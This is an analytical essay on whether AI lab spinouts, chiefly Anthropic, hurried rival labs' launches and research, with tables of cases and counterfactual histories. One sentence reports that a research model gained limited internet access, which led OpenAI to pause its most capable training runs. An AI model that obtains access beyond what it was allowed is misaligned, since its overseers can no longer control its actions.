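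Gan's model also describes a later period. Its takeoff begins once AI can automate the work of machine learning engineers, and the labs of 2021 were years away from that. The model's result depends on how many contenders remain when the takeoff begins, so a spinout counts fully if it has become a leading lab by then, however small it was at first, and has no effect if it has already failed or sold its team.

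## Whether rivals sped up in response to spinouts

In race models, labs hurry when they gain a rival, but showing that a real lab did so requires evidence about its decisions. The best-documented case is the launch of ChatGPT, which directly involves a spinout.

### ChatGPT, November 2022

Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI heard rumors in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Sam Altman told his staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on 30 November. One of the four recalled the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks", according to the fuller text of the Reuters story in Daily Sabah.

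OpenAI already had most of what it needed. Some employees were building a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. The same four people said OpenAI had at one point considered launching the assistant in March 2023 alongside GPT-4, its next big model.

A February 2023 New York Times article, republished by Khaleej Times, gave a similar account. OpenAI employees had spent the year preparing GPT-4 and were confused when they were suddenly told to release a chatbot based on an older model. ChatGPT came out thirteen days after they were told. The company had planned to release GPT-4 early in 2023 along with a few chatbots, but some executives worried that rivals, which the article did not name, would upstage them by releasing chatbots first. They also thought an early release would bring in feedback they could use to improve GPT-4.

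OpenAI's leaders gave Forbes a different explanation that same month, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Greg Brockman said nobody at the company had been "that enamored" of the chatbot. According to Forbes, Altman and his colleagues had shelved it that fall to work on tools for particular fields. They changed their minds in November because those tools had failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a wave of interest in AI. The passage does not mention a rival chatbot.

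These explanations are compatible, since a company can have several reasons for a launch. But a wish for feedback only explains why OpenAI would release something before GPT-4. It does not explain why the staff had only two weeks, whereas fear of being beaten does. OpenAI's leaders also had little reason to tell a magazine that they had scrambled to get ahead of former colleagues. The people who spoke to Reuters had possible motives too, given the planned share offerings. However, the Times had reported the fear of rivals more than three years earlier. (It cited three people for OpenAI's plans, but some of them may also have talked to Reuters, so the two reports do not amount to seven separate witnesses.)

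Few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT's launch. The highest guess in a betting pool on how many people would use it in its first week was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. Many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice the release. That suggests haste, but it does not show that OpenAI skipped safety tests. The company placed fewer restrictions on ChatGPT than on its image generator, DALL-E 2, but the Times reported that Altman already considered DALL-E 2's restrictions heavy-handed, so rivalry may not have been the cause.

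### How much time the rush saved

In the rush, OpenAI's staff updated an unreleased chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, an existing model, rather than building a new one. GPT-4, a much better model, was nearly ready. The rush brought forward the date when the public could use such a chatbot, so any effect on the technology itself had to come later, through money and competition.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If it would otherwise have held ChatGPT until then, the rumor about Anthropic brought the launch forward by about three and a half months. But the wish for feedback and the excitement over image generators might have led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT before GPT-4 anyway. If it would have launched in mid-January, the rumor brought the release forward by only six to seven weeks. If the two dates are equally likely, the average is about eleven weeks.

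Two to three months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the speedup, but a very uncertain one. The speedup would be zero if OpenAI would have launched in November anyway for other reasons. It could be more than four months if GPT-4 would otherwise have launched later than March. The March date is an imperfect guide because ChatGPT's popularity had by then given OpenAI a lot of feedback and used up its computing power, and either could have changed when GPT-4 came out.

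The boom that followed was far larger than OpenAI had planned. Within about two months, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and Microsoft had agreed to a $10 billion deal. The Chinese company Baidu was preparing a chatbot for March, and Anthropic was reportedly seeking $300 million. Capelouto (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT turns 1 today* that ChatGPT's ease of use had led to an "arms race" among the technology giants. Karen Hao, who co-wrote the Atlantic article, told Tech Policy Press that there had always been drama at OpenAI but that the stakes were lower before ChatGPT.

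The November rush doesn't account for this whole boom. OpenAI planned to release chatbots with GPT-4 within months, and Google's chief executive has said that his company would probably have launched one too. The rush brought the boom forward by roughly as much as it brought forward the launch, if either company's release would have set off a similar boom. If spending on AI doubled every year once the boom began, starting eleven weeks earlier would mean about 16% more spending at any later date, but the field would still be only eleven weeks ahead.

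The real difference could be smaller, because a first public chatbot built on GPT-4 might have caused even more excitement and made up some of the lost time. It could also be larger, because a public release did not guarantee a boom. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped earlier in 2022, and Meta withdrew another AI project, Galactica, after three days. If ChatGPT succeeded partly through luck, the next attempt might have failed. But GPT-4 was a much better model, so a delay of years is unlikely.

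### Why Anthropic held Claude back

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had been holding back the first Claude for months. Dario Amodei knew that releasing it could make the company rich and famous. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates Claude's training to the spring of 2022, but Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* places the end of training in the summer. The two dates may refer to different versions or stages.

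Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He compared the choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, though both would do better by cooperating. He suspected he had been right, but said "it's not totally clear-cut". In a February 2026 interview reported by NDTV, he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that an early release might have left too little time to build bigger systems safely. He said Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting, but that "probably the world gained a few months".

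Anthropic probably did make a sacrifice by waiting, though Amodei benefits from telling the story. The company may also have had practical reasons to wait. OpenAI, a much larger company, ran short of processing power when ChatGPT became popular, and a startup of 50 people would have struggled to serve millions of users.

Amodei's "few months" estimate compares what happened with what might have happened if Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022. By that comparison, holding Claude back may have delayed the boom by about three months. But if the people who spoke to Reuters are right, rumors about the project helped cause the launch that Amodei was trying not to provoke. In that case, building Claude brought the boom forward by two or three months compared with never building it.

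The restraint might have worked better if OpenAI had known about it. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, has studied *costly signals*, which are statements or actions whose sender pays a price for failing to follow through. Withholding a finished product can serve a similar purpose, because it costs more the longer it goes on and a company that only pretended to be cautious would be unlikely to do it. But a signal can only reassure someone who receives it. OpenAI's leaders seem to have heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot without hearing that it did not want to release one first. Anthropic published its explanation in March 2023, when it was already offering Claude to customers. (Whether it kept to the same policy when it released Claude 3 a year later is a separate dispute.)

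### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* reported in December 2022 that the company had reassigned staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products until a conference in May. The article drew on memos and audio obtained by the New York Times. Chief executive Sundar Pichai also declared a "code red", an emergency in which staff put other plans aside. By January, Google planned to show more than 20 new products that year and a search engine with chatbot features, according to a Times article in the Deccan Herald.

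This is strong evidence of a response, because it comes from internal documents as well as anonymous sources. Pichai has since confirmed part of it. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as saying that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said the product still had many problems and that people would not have accepted it from Google.

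The amount of time Google saved is harder to estimate. The company opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. If Pichai meant that Google would otherwise have released it a few months after ChatGPT's debut, Bard arrived roughly when it would have anyway. If he meant that Google would have worked on Bard for a few more months, the company saved that time. The effect on the rest of Google's AI work was probably larger, since a plan for more than 20 products involves far more people than one chatbot does.

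Pichai's explanation also suggests that Google lowered its standards. In 2022 the company thought its chatbot was not good enough to release, but it later released AI products with serious flaws. Goldman recalls the backlash over inaccurate text and images from the first Gemini model, and the AI search summaries that advised people to eat glue and rocks. These failures were more embarrassing than dangerous, but releasing flawed products fits the definition of racing better than an early launch alone does.

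Google was responding to OpenAI, so its response counts against spinouts only if OpenAI is one. Anthropic contributed indirectly. If its chatbot project brought ChatGPT's release forward by eleven weeks, Google also became alarmed about eleven weeks earlier. Those weeks are part of the same earlier start to the boom, so adding them to the first estimate would count them twice.

### Reasoning models and coding tools

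Anthropic has also sped up because of OpenAI. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. According to three people cited by Daily Sabah, he did so after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. OpenAI's example probably saved Anthropic weeks or months at most. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model in January 2025, so Anthropic would soon have seen the method's promise even without OpenAI.

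A year later, OpenAI was the one responding to Anthropic. OpenAI had an early lead in AI tools for programmers, but by late 2025 Claude had overtaken it among businesses by some measures, according to Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025). Anthropic then released a major update to Claude Code, its coding tool. Daily Sabah reports that OpenAI responded by moving more resources into its own tool, Codex, and focusing more on business software. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives called Anthropic's rise a "code red" and a "wake-up call", and that OpenAI then changed its strategy.

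Anthropic almost certainly caused the change. OpenAI's executives acknowledged it, even though that meant admitting a rival had overtaken them. But nobody has shown which products came out earlier as a result, or by how much. OpenAI would certainly have kept building coding tools anyway, and it had to take the people and chips it moved to Codex from other work.

Even so, a shift toward coding may speed up AI more than a shift toward shopping or video, because AI companies use coding tools to build their next models. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model to have "played a significant role in creating itself". According to ForkLog, OpenAI's staff had used early versions to find bugs and evaluate performance. If competition from Anthropic brought such tools forward by even a month, the gain could carry over into later models. 第一财经's *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先*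 (2026) reports a market rumor that Google was developing a stronger coding model to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Releases on the same day

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex minutes after Anthropic released a competing model, according to *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* (Ropek, 2026). ForkLog reports that both companies had planned to launch at the same time, and that Anthropic then moved its launch forward by 15 minutes. This speed-up is precisely measured but matters little, because both models were already finished and the companies were competing for headlines.

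Anthropic and OpenAI also made announcements on the same day three times that autumn. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and a little later OpenAI said it would soon release its new model, Astra. But 第一财经 reports that Altman said Astra's training had been complete for some time, and that OpenAI had slowed work on later models to leave enough time for safety. OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. So OpenAI may have hurried its publicity in the same months it slowed some of its research.

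On 22 September, OpenAI released two cheaper versions of Astra, called GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The headline of *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (Riley, 2026) presents OpenAI as responding to Anthropic. *最高降50%，OpenAI、Anthropic同日降价推新模型* (吕, 2026) gives the opposite order, with Anthropic about an hour and a half behind OpenAI. Nobody can build a model in that time, so neither company can have built its model in response to the other's release. Each company might have known of the other's plans in advance, but a press description of a launch as a counterattack is not by itself evidence that it was one.

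The companies may have been responding to something else. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) describes a price war between them but also points to cost-conscious customers and cheaper models with downloadable weights. 吕 says that Chinese open models had pushed American companies toward lower prices months earlier. This kind of pressure would exist even if Anthropic's founders had never left OpenAI.

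It is also unclear whether a price war speeds up AI. Lower prices spread AI into more businesses, but Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that they make it harder for labs to profit from their models. Less profit could mean less money for research. The September releases were not a major step forward in capabilities. Two days before them, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

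吕 describes another pair of releases on 7 October, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT to build charts, forms and small tools as part of its answers, and Anthropic released the inexpensive Claude Haiku 5.5. These products had little in common, which makes it more plausible that the timing was a coincidence.

Companies that make frequent announcements should sometimes make them on the same day by chance. If each made 20 a year, scattered at random over 250 working days, two companies would share a date 1.6 times a year on average (20 × 20 / 250). All four of the 2026 dates fell between Tuesday and Thursday. If the companies avoid Mondays and Fridays, leaving about 150 days, the average rises to 2.7. Four is a little more than that, but the number of announcements is a guess, and journalists notice shared dates and ignore the days when only one company had news.

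### The race to sell shares

In May 2026, many advisers still expected OpenAI to take the first formal step toward a public listing. It had told some investors that it might sell shares as early as September. Anthropic announced a confidential filing with American regulators on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later. Reuters says that each company wanted to list first because that would influence how investors value the other and help establish its own chief executive as the industry's leading voice.

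Anthropic has since listed its shares. At OpenAI, the hurry reportedly caused a quarrel between Altman and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, who doubted the company could meet the requirements so quickly. Three people told Reuters that Altman told Friar to figure it out or find bankers and lawyers who could. Another person said Friar later told advisers the leadership agreed on the timing. Altman said publicly he did not want to rush.

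The dates alone are weak evidence of haste, because a company that hopes to list in September has to file by about June. The quarrel is better evidence, but it concerns accounts and legal paperwork, not AI development. An earlier listing could speed up AI development by giving a lab money for chips sooner. It could also slow it by bringing more outside scrutiny and shareholders who dislike spending on research that will not pay off for years. Neither effect can be dated yet.

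### DeepSeek and Gemini 3

OpenAI has also said it would speed up in response to rivals that were not spinouts. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a lab founded by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a reasoning model that was impressive for its price. Altman called it "legit invigorating" to have a new competitor and promised that "we will pull up some releases", in a post quoted by TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek 'impressive'*.

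Altman's public promise to hurry because of DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI's next release, a small reasoning model called o3-mini, was due anyway. He had an obvious reason to present an existing schedule as a quick response. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* points out that OpenAI had said in December that the model could be out by the end of January, after outside researchers had tested it. On 17 January Altman said it was about two weeks away, and OpenAI released it on 31 January, as planned. DeepSeek may have affected later products, but it brought o3-mini forward by a few days at most.

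In December 2025, Altman declared a code red to improve ChatGPT. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's best model on a number of tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the declaration. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reported that OpenAI had moved the release up from later in the month. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red had determined the date. She told reporters the model had been in development for many months, and other executives said customers had been testing it for several weeks.

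OpenAI could have finished the model before the alarm and still released it early because of Gemini 3. The model launched on 11 December instead of later that month, as originally planned, so the release moved up by less than three weeks. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* adds that some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model. If so, OpenAI overruled them, although it is unclear whether their concern was safety.

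During the code red, Altman also told staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Many safety researchers worry more about autonomous agents than about better chatbots, so a rival's success may have postponed riskier work for a while. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared code reds before to focus people on one goal.

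### Counting the cases

The table sorts these cases by the company that prompted the response. The figures for time saved are rough estimates based on the dates above.

| Trigger | Who responded, and when | What changed | Time saved | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI, November 2022 | Launch of ChatGPT | Two to three months | Strong on haste, less certain on the length |
| Anthropic | OpenAI, from late 2025 | More resources for coding and business tools | Unknown | Strong on the shift, none on dates |
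| Anthropic | OpenAI, June 2026 | Filing to sell shares | Unknown, perhaps none | Order of filings, reported quarrel |
| Anthropic | OpenAI, 1 September 2026 | Announcement of Astra | None shown | Timing only |
| OpenAI | Google, from December 2022 | Bard and many other AI products | Up to a few months | Strong on haste, vague on the length |
| OpenAI | Anthropic, late 2024 | More work on reasoning models | Weeks or months | Three unnamed sources |
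| OpenAI | Anthropic, 5 February 2026 | Launch of Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 minutes | One trade publication |
| DeepSeek | OpenAI, January 2025 | Releases including o3-mini | A few days at most | Altman's promise, but an existing schedule |
| Google | OpenAI, December 2025 | Launch of GPT-5.2 | Less than three weeks | Press reports, partly denied |
| Unclear | OpenAI and Anthropic, 22 September and 7 October 2026 | Cheaper models and new features | None shown | Timing only |

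Nine rows have an identifiable trigger. Anthropic, a clear spinout, accounts for four of them, and counting OpenAI as a spinout too raises the total to seven. But this tally counts a 15-minute change the same as a three-month one. Six rows remain after excluding the share filing, the Astra announcement and the 15-minute change, which concern only money or publicity. Two of the six are responses to Anthropic, two to OpenAI and two to companies that were not spinouts. Spinouts therefore account for one third of the remaining responses, or two thirds if OpenAI is included.

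Of the speed-ups that have been estimated, the longest were responses to Anthropic and OpenAI, while responses to DeepSeek and Google saved days or weeks. The date may explain this difference more than the kind of company does. In 2022 labs had finished technology that they had not yet turned into products, so an alarmed executive could bring a launch forward by months. By 2025 labs were releasing models every few weeks and had much less delay to remove.

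No row in the table has xAI, Mistral or any of the newer spinouts as its trigger, even though Grok 4 led an independent index in July 2025. These labs may have worried their rivals without anyone reporting it. OpenAI responds in seven of the ten rows, alone or with Anthropic, partly because OpenAI employees talk to journalists so often. A lab with more discreet staff could react just as strongly and never appear in the table. Reporters also have little reason to write about a launch that rivals ignored, so nobody knows how often a strong new model produced no response.

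The table may miss the most important kind of pressure, because a lab that always works at full speed has no date on which it sped up. Goldman wrote in December 2025 that OpenAI could not slow down because it was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed growing revenue to satisfy investors. A company in that position might train its next model as fast as it can whether or not a rival has released anything that week. If Anthropic's presence adds to that constant pressure, its effect could be much larger than the few months visible in the table, but launch dates cannot show it.

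## What would have happened without the 2021 split

The claim that a competitor like Anthropic would have appeared anyway can mean that some third rival to OpenAI and Google would have emerged eventually, which is easy to believe, or that a rival as strong as Anthropic would have emerged at about the same time. Most of the facts that people cite for the second claim support only the first.

### What other labs had in 2021 and 2022

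By the time the group left OpenAI, the lab had published how it built its models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that each tenfold increase in a model's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside it, cut its prediction error by about 16%, as long as data and computing power didn't run short. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) then described GPT-3. Five of the first paper's ten authors and eight of the second's 31 soon went to Anthropic.

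Other labs followed within two years. The table lists some of the large models they announced before ChatGPT came out. The last column gives a rough estimate of each model's training computation relative to GPT-3's, calculated by multiplying the model's parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) it processed in training. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens.

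| Model | Lab | Announced | Parameters | Tokens processed | Computation (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 200 billion | About 40 billion | 0.15 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 2.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.6 |
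| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 1.9 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 8.0 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | About 300 billion | 1.0 |

DeepMind had trained Gopher by the end of 2020, about half a year after the GPT-3 paper and just as Amodei's group was leaving OpenAI, but kept it private for a year. With Chinchilla, DeepMind then corrected OpenAI's scaling laws, which had led labs to build models that were too large and trained on too little text. So the replacement view is right that the technical knowledge had already spread without the split. The Chinese models were further behind than their size suggested. Huawei's had more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained with only about a sixth of the computation.

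None of this made a third lab a contender alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2023 LMSYS, a group of university researchers, ranked chatbots by having people choose between two anonymous answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 came first and Anthropic's Claude second, ahead of the older model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Google's PaLM 2 came well below all three, although Google had far more chips and its researchers had invented the transformer. Anthropic had only about 160 employees that summer, according to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026). Experience building GPT-3 seems to have mattered more than chips.

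Google would have been a contender with or without the split. Meta came close to the frontier in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, DeepSeek came close in January 2025 with R1, and xAI reached it in July 2025 with Grok 4. None of these companies owed its existence to Anthropic, so a third strong rival would almost certainly have appeared by about 2025. But Llama 3.1 came out 14 months after Claude took second place, and Grok 4 came out 26 months after. These companies also competed alongside Anthropic, so they count as replacements for it only if they would have been stronger or arrived earlier in its absence.

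A true replacement would be a company that failed or stayed small because Anthropic had taken the money and staff it needed. Inflection is the best candidate. By its own tests, its model was only slightly behind GPT-4 in March 2024, ten months after Claude's result, but Microsoft hired most of its staff that same month. Without Anthropic, Amazon would have been looking for a lab to back, and its billions might have kept Inflection going. Cohere, which former Google researchers started in 2019, and Israel's AI21 Labs are weaker candidates, because neither had trained anything close to GPT-4 when Amazon made its first large investment in Anthropic in September 2023. Even with that money, neither could have produced a strong model before about late 2024.

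### If the group had stayed at OpenAI

Keeping the group would have taken major changes at OpenAI. *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei set two terms, reporting to the board and not working with Brockman, and that both were refused. Kevin Roose's account in The Atlantic, which 量子位 and 龙 both summarise in Chinese, adds a third term, that a safety team under Amodei could block new product releases. In 龙's version, Amodei expected Altman to say no and hoped the demand would push him into a compromise. Three people told the New York Times, in a passage quoted by Willison (2023), that Amodei and other researchers had also asked the board to remove Altman, and left after that failed.

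Preventing the split would therefore have required Amodei to give in or Altman to give up much of his power, not just a slightly better conversation in 2020.

Suppose first that Amodei had given in and the group had stayed at OpenAI. When the group announced that it was leaving, 龙 recounts, colleagues asked who was going to train GPT-4. OpenAI finished training it without them in August 2022, twenty months later. The work might have gone faster if they had stayed. But OpenAI would not have heard rumors of an Anthropic chatbot, and the rush those rumors caused probably brought ChatGPT forward by two to three months.

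These effects cancel out if the group would have saved OpenAI two to three months on GPT-4 and the chatbots it planned to release with it. OpenAI would have had to work about 11% to 18% faster, doing 20 months' work in 17 or 18. The group could plausibly have made that difference, since it included the head of research and the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, though nobody has measured it. The first popular chatbot might then have come out at about the same time as it did, but running on a much better model. On these assumptions, the split hurried the chatbot's release but slowed the underlying technology, at least until the spring of 2023.

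If Altman had instead accepted the veto, the boom would probably have started later. Amodei could have held back ChatGPT, as he later held back the first Claude. He could not have stopped Google, whose chief executive says it would probably have launched a chatbot within months. So the veto might have delayed the boom by about half a year, provided that OpenAI's board and investors upheld it. They would have been under heavy pressure to overrule him the first time he blocked a launch.

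Both versions leave OpenAI and Google as the only contenders in 2023, and neither version looks stable. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* dates the fight over control of the language models to 2018–2019, so any truce would have had to hold between people already at odds for two years.

### If the group had joined DeepMind

Amodei considered moving to DeepMind in 2019, according to Roose. 量子位 reports that he had written to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure would probably override it. Jared Kaplan suggested starting a company instead, arguing that Amodei would feel uneasy wherever he went, according to 量子位, or that he could take everyone who cared about safety with him, according to 龙. Both summarize the same article, so they don't confirm each other, but Roose interviewed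 more than 150 people and obtained internal emails.

If Amodei had left alone for DeepMind in 2019, OpenAI would have lost its strongest advocate of scaling just before GPT-3, its most important test of the idea. Sutskever and others at OpenAI also believed in scaling, so GPT-3 would probably still have appeared, perhaps six months to a year later. DeepMind, then best known for game-playing systems and protein folding, would have gained someone who wanted to spend heavily on language models. Of all the alternatives, this one seems the most likely to have slowed the field, but its effect is also the hardest to estimate because Google was already building its own large language models.

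If the whole group had moved to Google at the end of 2020, the move would have done little more than shift researchers from one frontier lab to another. OpenAI would have lost the same people, and DeepMind was already training Gopher. Google would have had a stronger team and would probably have kept its models private for longer than a startup could, as it did with its own chatbot. OpenAI might still have rushed out ChatGPT. DeepMind published a paper about its chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI's executives could have worried about Sparrow as easily as about Claude.

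The group might not have stayed at DeepMind either. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had tried for years to win more independence from Google and had failed. People who had just left OpenAI over control and commercial pressure would have met the same problem within months.

### If a different group had left later

Many other people at OpenAI eventually had reasons to leave, as Sutskever and Murati did in 2024. It is unclear whether a group that started in 2023 or 2024 could still have become a frontier competitor.

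*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or about 14-fold over three years. Anthropic started with $124 million in 2021, so a group would have needed about $1.7 billion to start from an equivalent position in 2024. The founders of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab both raised similar sums, which shows that investors would still fund a famous team, but neither company has reached the frontier. Anthropic took about two years to offer a model to the public, so even a successful group from 2024 would not have become a contender until 2026.

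Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI on unusually good terms. In a private Slack channel named BATNA, a negotiating term for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", they worked out whom to recruit, where to find money and how many chips they needed. They then hired lawyers and agreed with OpenAI that they could recruit its staff for a few weeks but would then not approach any of them for a year. They could take some internal research documents, and both sides promised not to disparage each other, according to 龙. By 2024 OpenAI's researchers were worth far more to it, and it would have had strong reason to fight to keep them. California law bars most agreements that forbid employees to join or start a competitor, but no law requires a company to give departing employees its research documents.

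OpenAI may have been generous because Anthropic did not look like much of a threat. According to 量子位, the founders planned a lab of about fifty people and thought artificial general intelligence would cost roughly $10 billion to build. In 2021, a company that could replace Anthropic would have looked like a small research group.

The strongest late spinout would have been Amodei's own group, leaving in 2023 instead of 2020. It would have known how to train GPT-4 and could have raised money during a boom. This replacement would have been as strong as Anthropic, or nearly as strong, but more than two years late. It would also have depended on the same people falling out with the same managers.

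The table compares these histories. It leaves out Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs, which would probably have existed in all of them.

| History | Leading labs in mid-2023 | Leading labs in late 2026 | First hugely popular chatbot | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | November 2022 | None |
| Group stays without a veto | OpenAI, Google | Two | Late 2022 to March 2023 | The group makes GPT-4 up to 18% faster |
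| Group stays with a veto | OpenAI, Google | Two | Mid-2023 | The veto survives commercial pressure |
| Group joins DeepMind in late 2020 | OpenAI, Google | Two, with Google stronger | November 2022 to March 2023 | Google keeps the group's models private |
| Another group leaves OpenAI in 2023–24 | OpenAI, Google | Two or three | Late 2022 to March 2023 | Investors pay about 14 times more for the same start |

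Without the split, the number of leading labs would have been different for years, whereas the chatbot's launch date would have changed only by months. So if the split greatly affected the pace of AI, it probably did so after 2023, through competition that launch dates don't capture. A united OpenAI might have moved more slowly in 2025 and 2026 with Google as its only major rival, or it might have moved faster because it would have had both companies' researchers and customers and trained one set of models instead of two.

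### The attempt to merge in November 2023

OpenAI's board explored reversing the split in 2023. After firing Altman on 17 November, it approached Amodei about becoming chief executive and possibly merging OpenAI with Anthropic. He declined both, according to two people briefed on the matter and cited in TechCentral's *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023). The Information reported that the merger proposal was part of an effort to persuade him to take the job, and that he was one of at least four executives the board had approached.

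Sutskever, who was on the board, later described Anthropic as keener in sworn testimony. He said the company at first expressed "excitement" about a merger, The Information reported. The talks soon collapsed over what he called practical obstacles, which Marketing AI Institute thinks probably involved the companies' complicated agreements with investors. Sutskever also testified that other directors were much more supportive than he was. One of them, Helen Toner, publicly denied having set up the call with Anthropic and disputed his account of what the others thought. The accounts of Amodei's answer are compatible, since he could have been interested on Saturday and said no by Monday.

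A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic might not have reduced the number of leading labs from three to two, because more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. If most of them had gone, the merger would have caused a much larger departure than the 2021 split it was meant to reverse. The merged company would have consisted largely of Anthropic's staff and OpenAI's models, and Microsoft would have had the team that built GPT-4.

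The episode also suggests that splits become harder to reverse as the companies take outside money. In December 2020 the two sides and their lawyers had a few documents to argue over. Three years later Anthropic had taken money from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI from Microsoft, so a merger would have required three of the world's largest companies to agree on who owned what.

### Spinouts in cars, disk drives and chips

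Economists have studied the same questions in older industries, where they can count hundreds of companies instead of a handful. *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital of the U.S. Automobile Industry* (Klepper, 2007) traces the origins of 725 companies that started making cars in the United States between 1895 and 1966, and identifies 145 of them as spinouts from other carmakers. Spinouts made up about half of all entrants around Detroit, compared with about 15% elsewhere. The most successful carmakers produced the most spinouts, and those spinouts tended to survive longest. Newcomers to Detroit without such a parent did no better than newcomers in other places, so the advantage apparently came from the founders' experience rather than the city.

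Many of the founders had quarreled with their backers. Ransom Olds, who had built the first popular cheap car, left his own company in 1904 because its managers wanted to make larger and more expensive ones. Henry Ford had left his investors in 1902, and they turned what remained of the company into Cadillac. When Olds's old company moved away from cheap cars, Ford took up the idea with the Model N in 1906 and the Model T in 1908. The replacement took two to four years to arrive and was far stronger than the original. This supports the replacement view's weaker claim well, although Ford had himself founded a spinout.

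The car industry's output grew from about 4,000 cars in 1900 to more than 4 million in 1929. The number of carmakers peaked at around 270 in 1909 and fell to fewer than ten by 1941. Spinouts helped build the industry, but most of its growth came while the number of companies was falling.

*Disagreements and Intra-Industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2010) proposes a model of why such splits happen. In the model, people in a company receive different information about the best strategy and weigh it differently. Someone leaves once the extra profit they expect from their own strategy exceeds the cost of starting a company. Disagreements are worth more money in a successful company, which explains why the best companies lose the most employees to spinoffs.

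In this model, the number of spinouts in an industry depends on the cost of starting a company and the possible profit, which have had opposite effects in AI. The cost has risen steeply since 2021, so only a large disagreement should be enough to make people leave. But the possible profit has risen even faster, which may be why so many researchers have left to start companies since 2023. The model therefore gives some support to the idea that another group would have left OpenAI eventually, but no reason to think that the group would have succeeded.

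In the disk-drive industry, spinouts often made products that their parents had turned down. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) describes how Seagate engineers had built working prototypes of a smaller, 3.5-inch drive by 1985. Seagate's main customers didn't want it, so the company shelved it. Former employees of Seagate and the drive maker MiniScribe started Conner Peripherals, which sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers. Seagate sold little to those customers, so Conner's early sales mostly added to the industry's total sales. Seagate brought out its own 3.5-inch drive about two years later, which is some evidence of how long the market might have waited without Conner.

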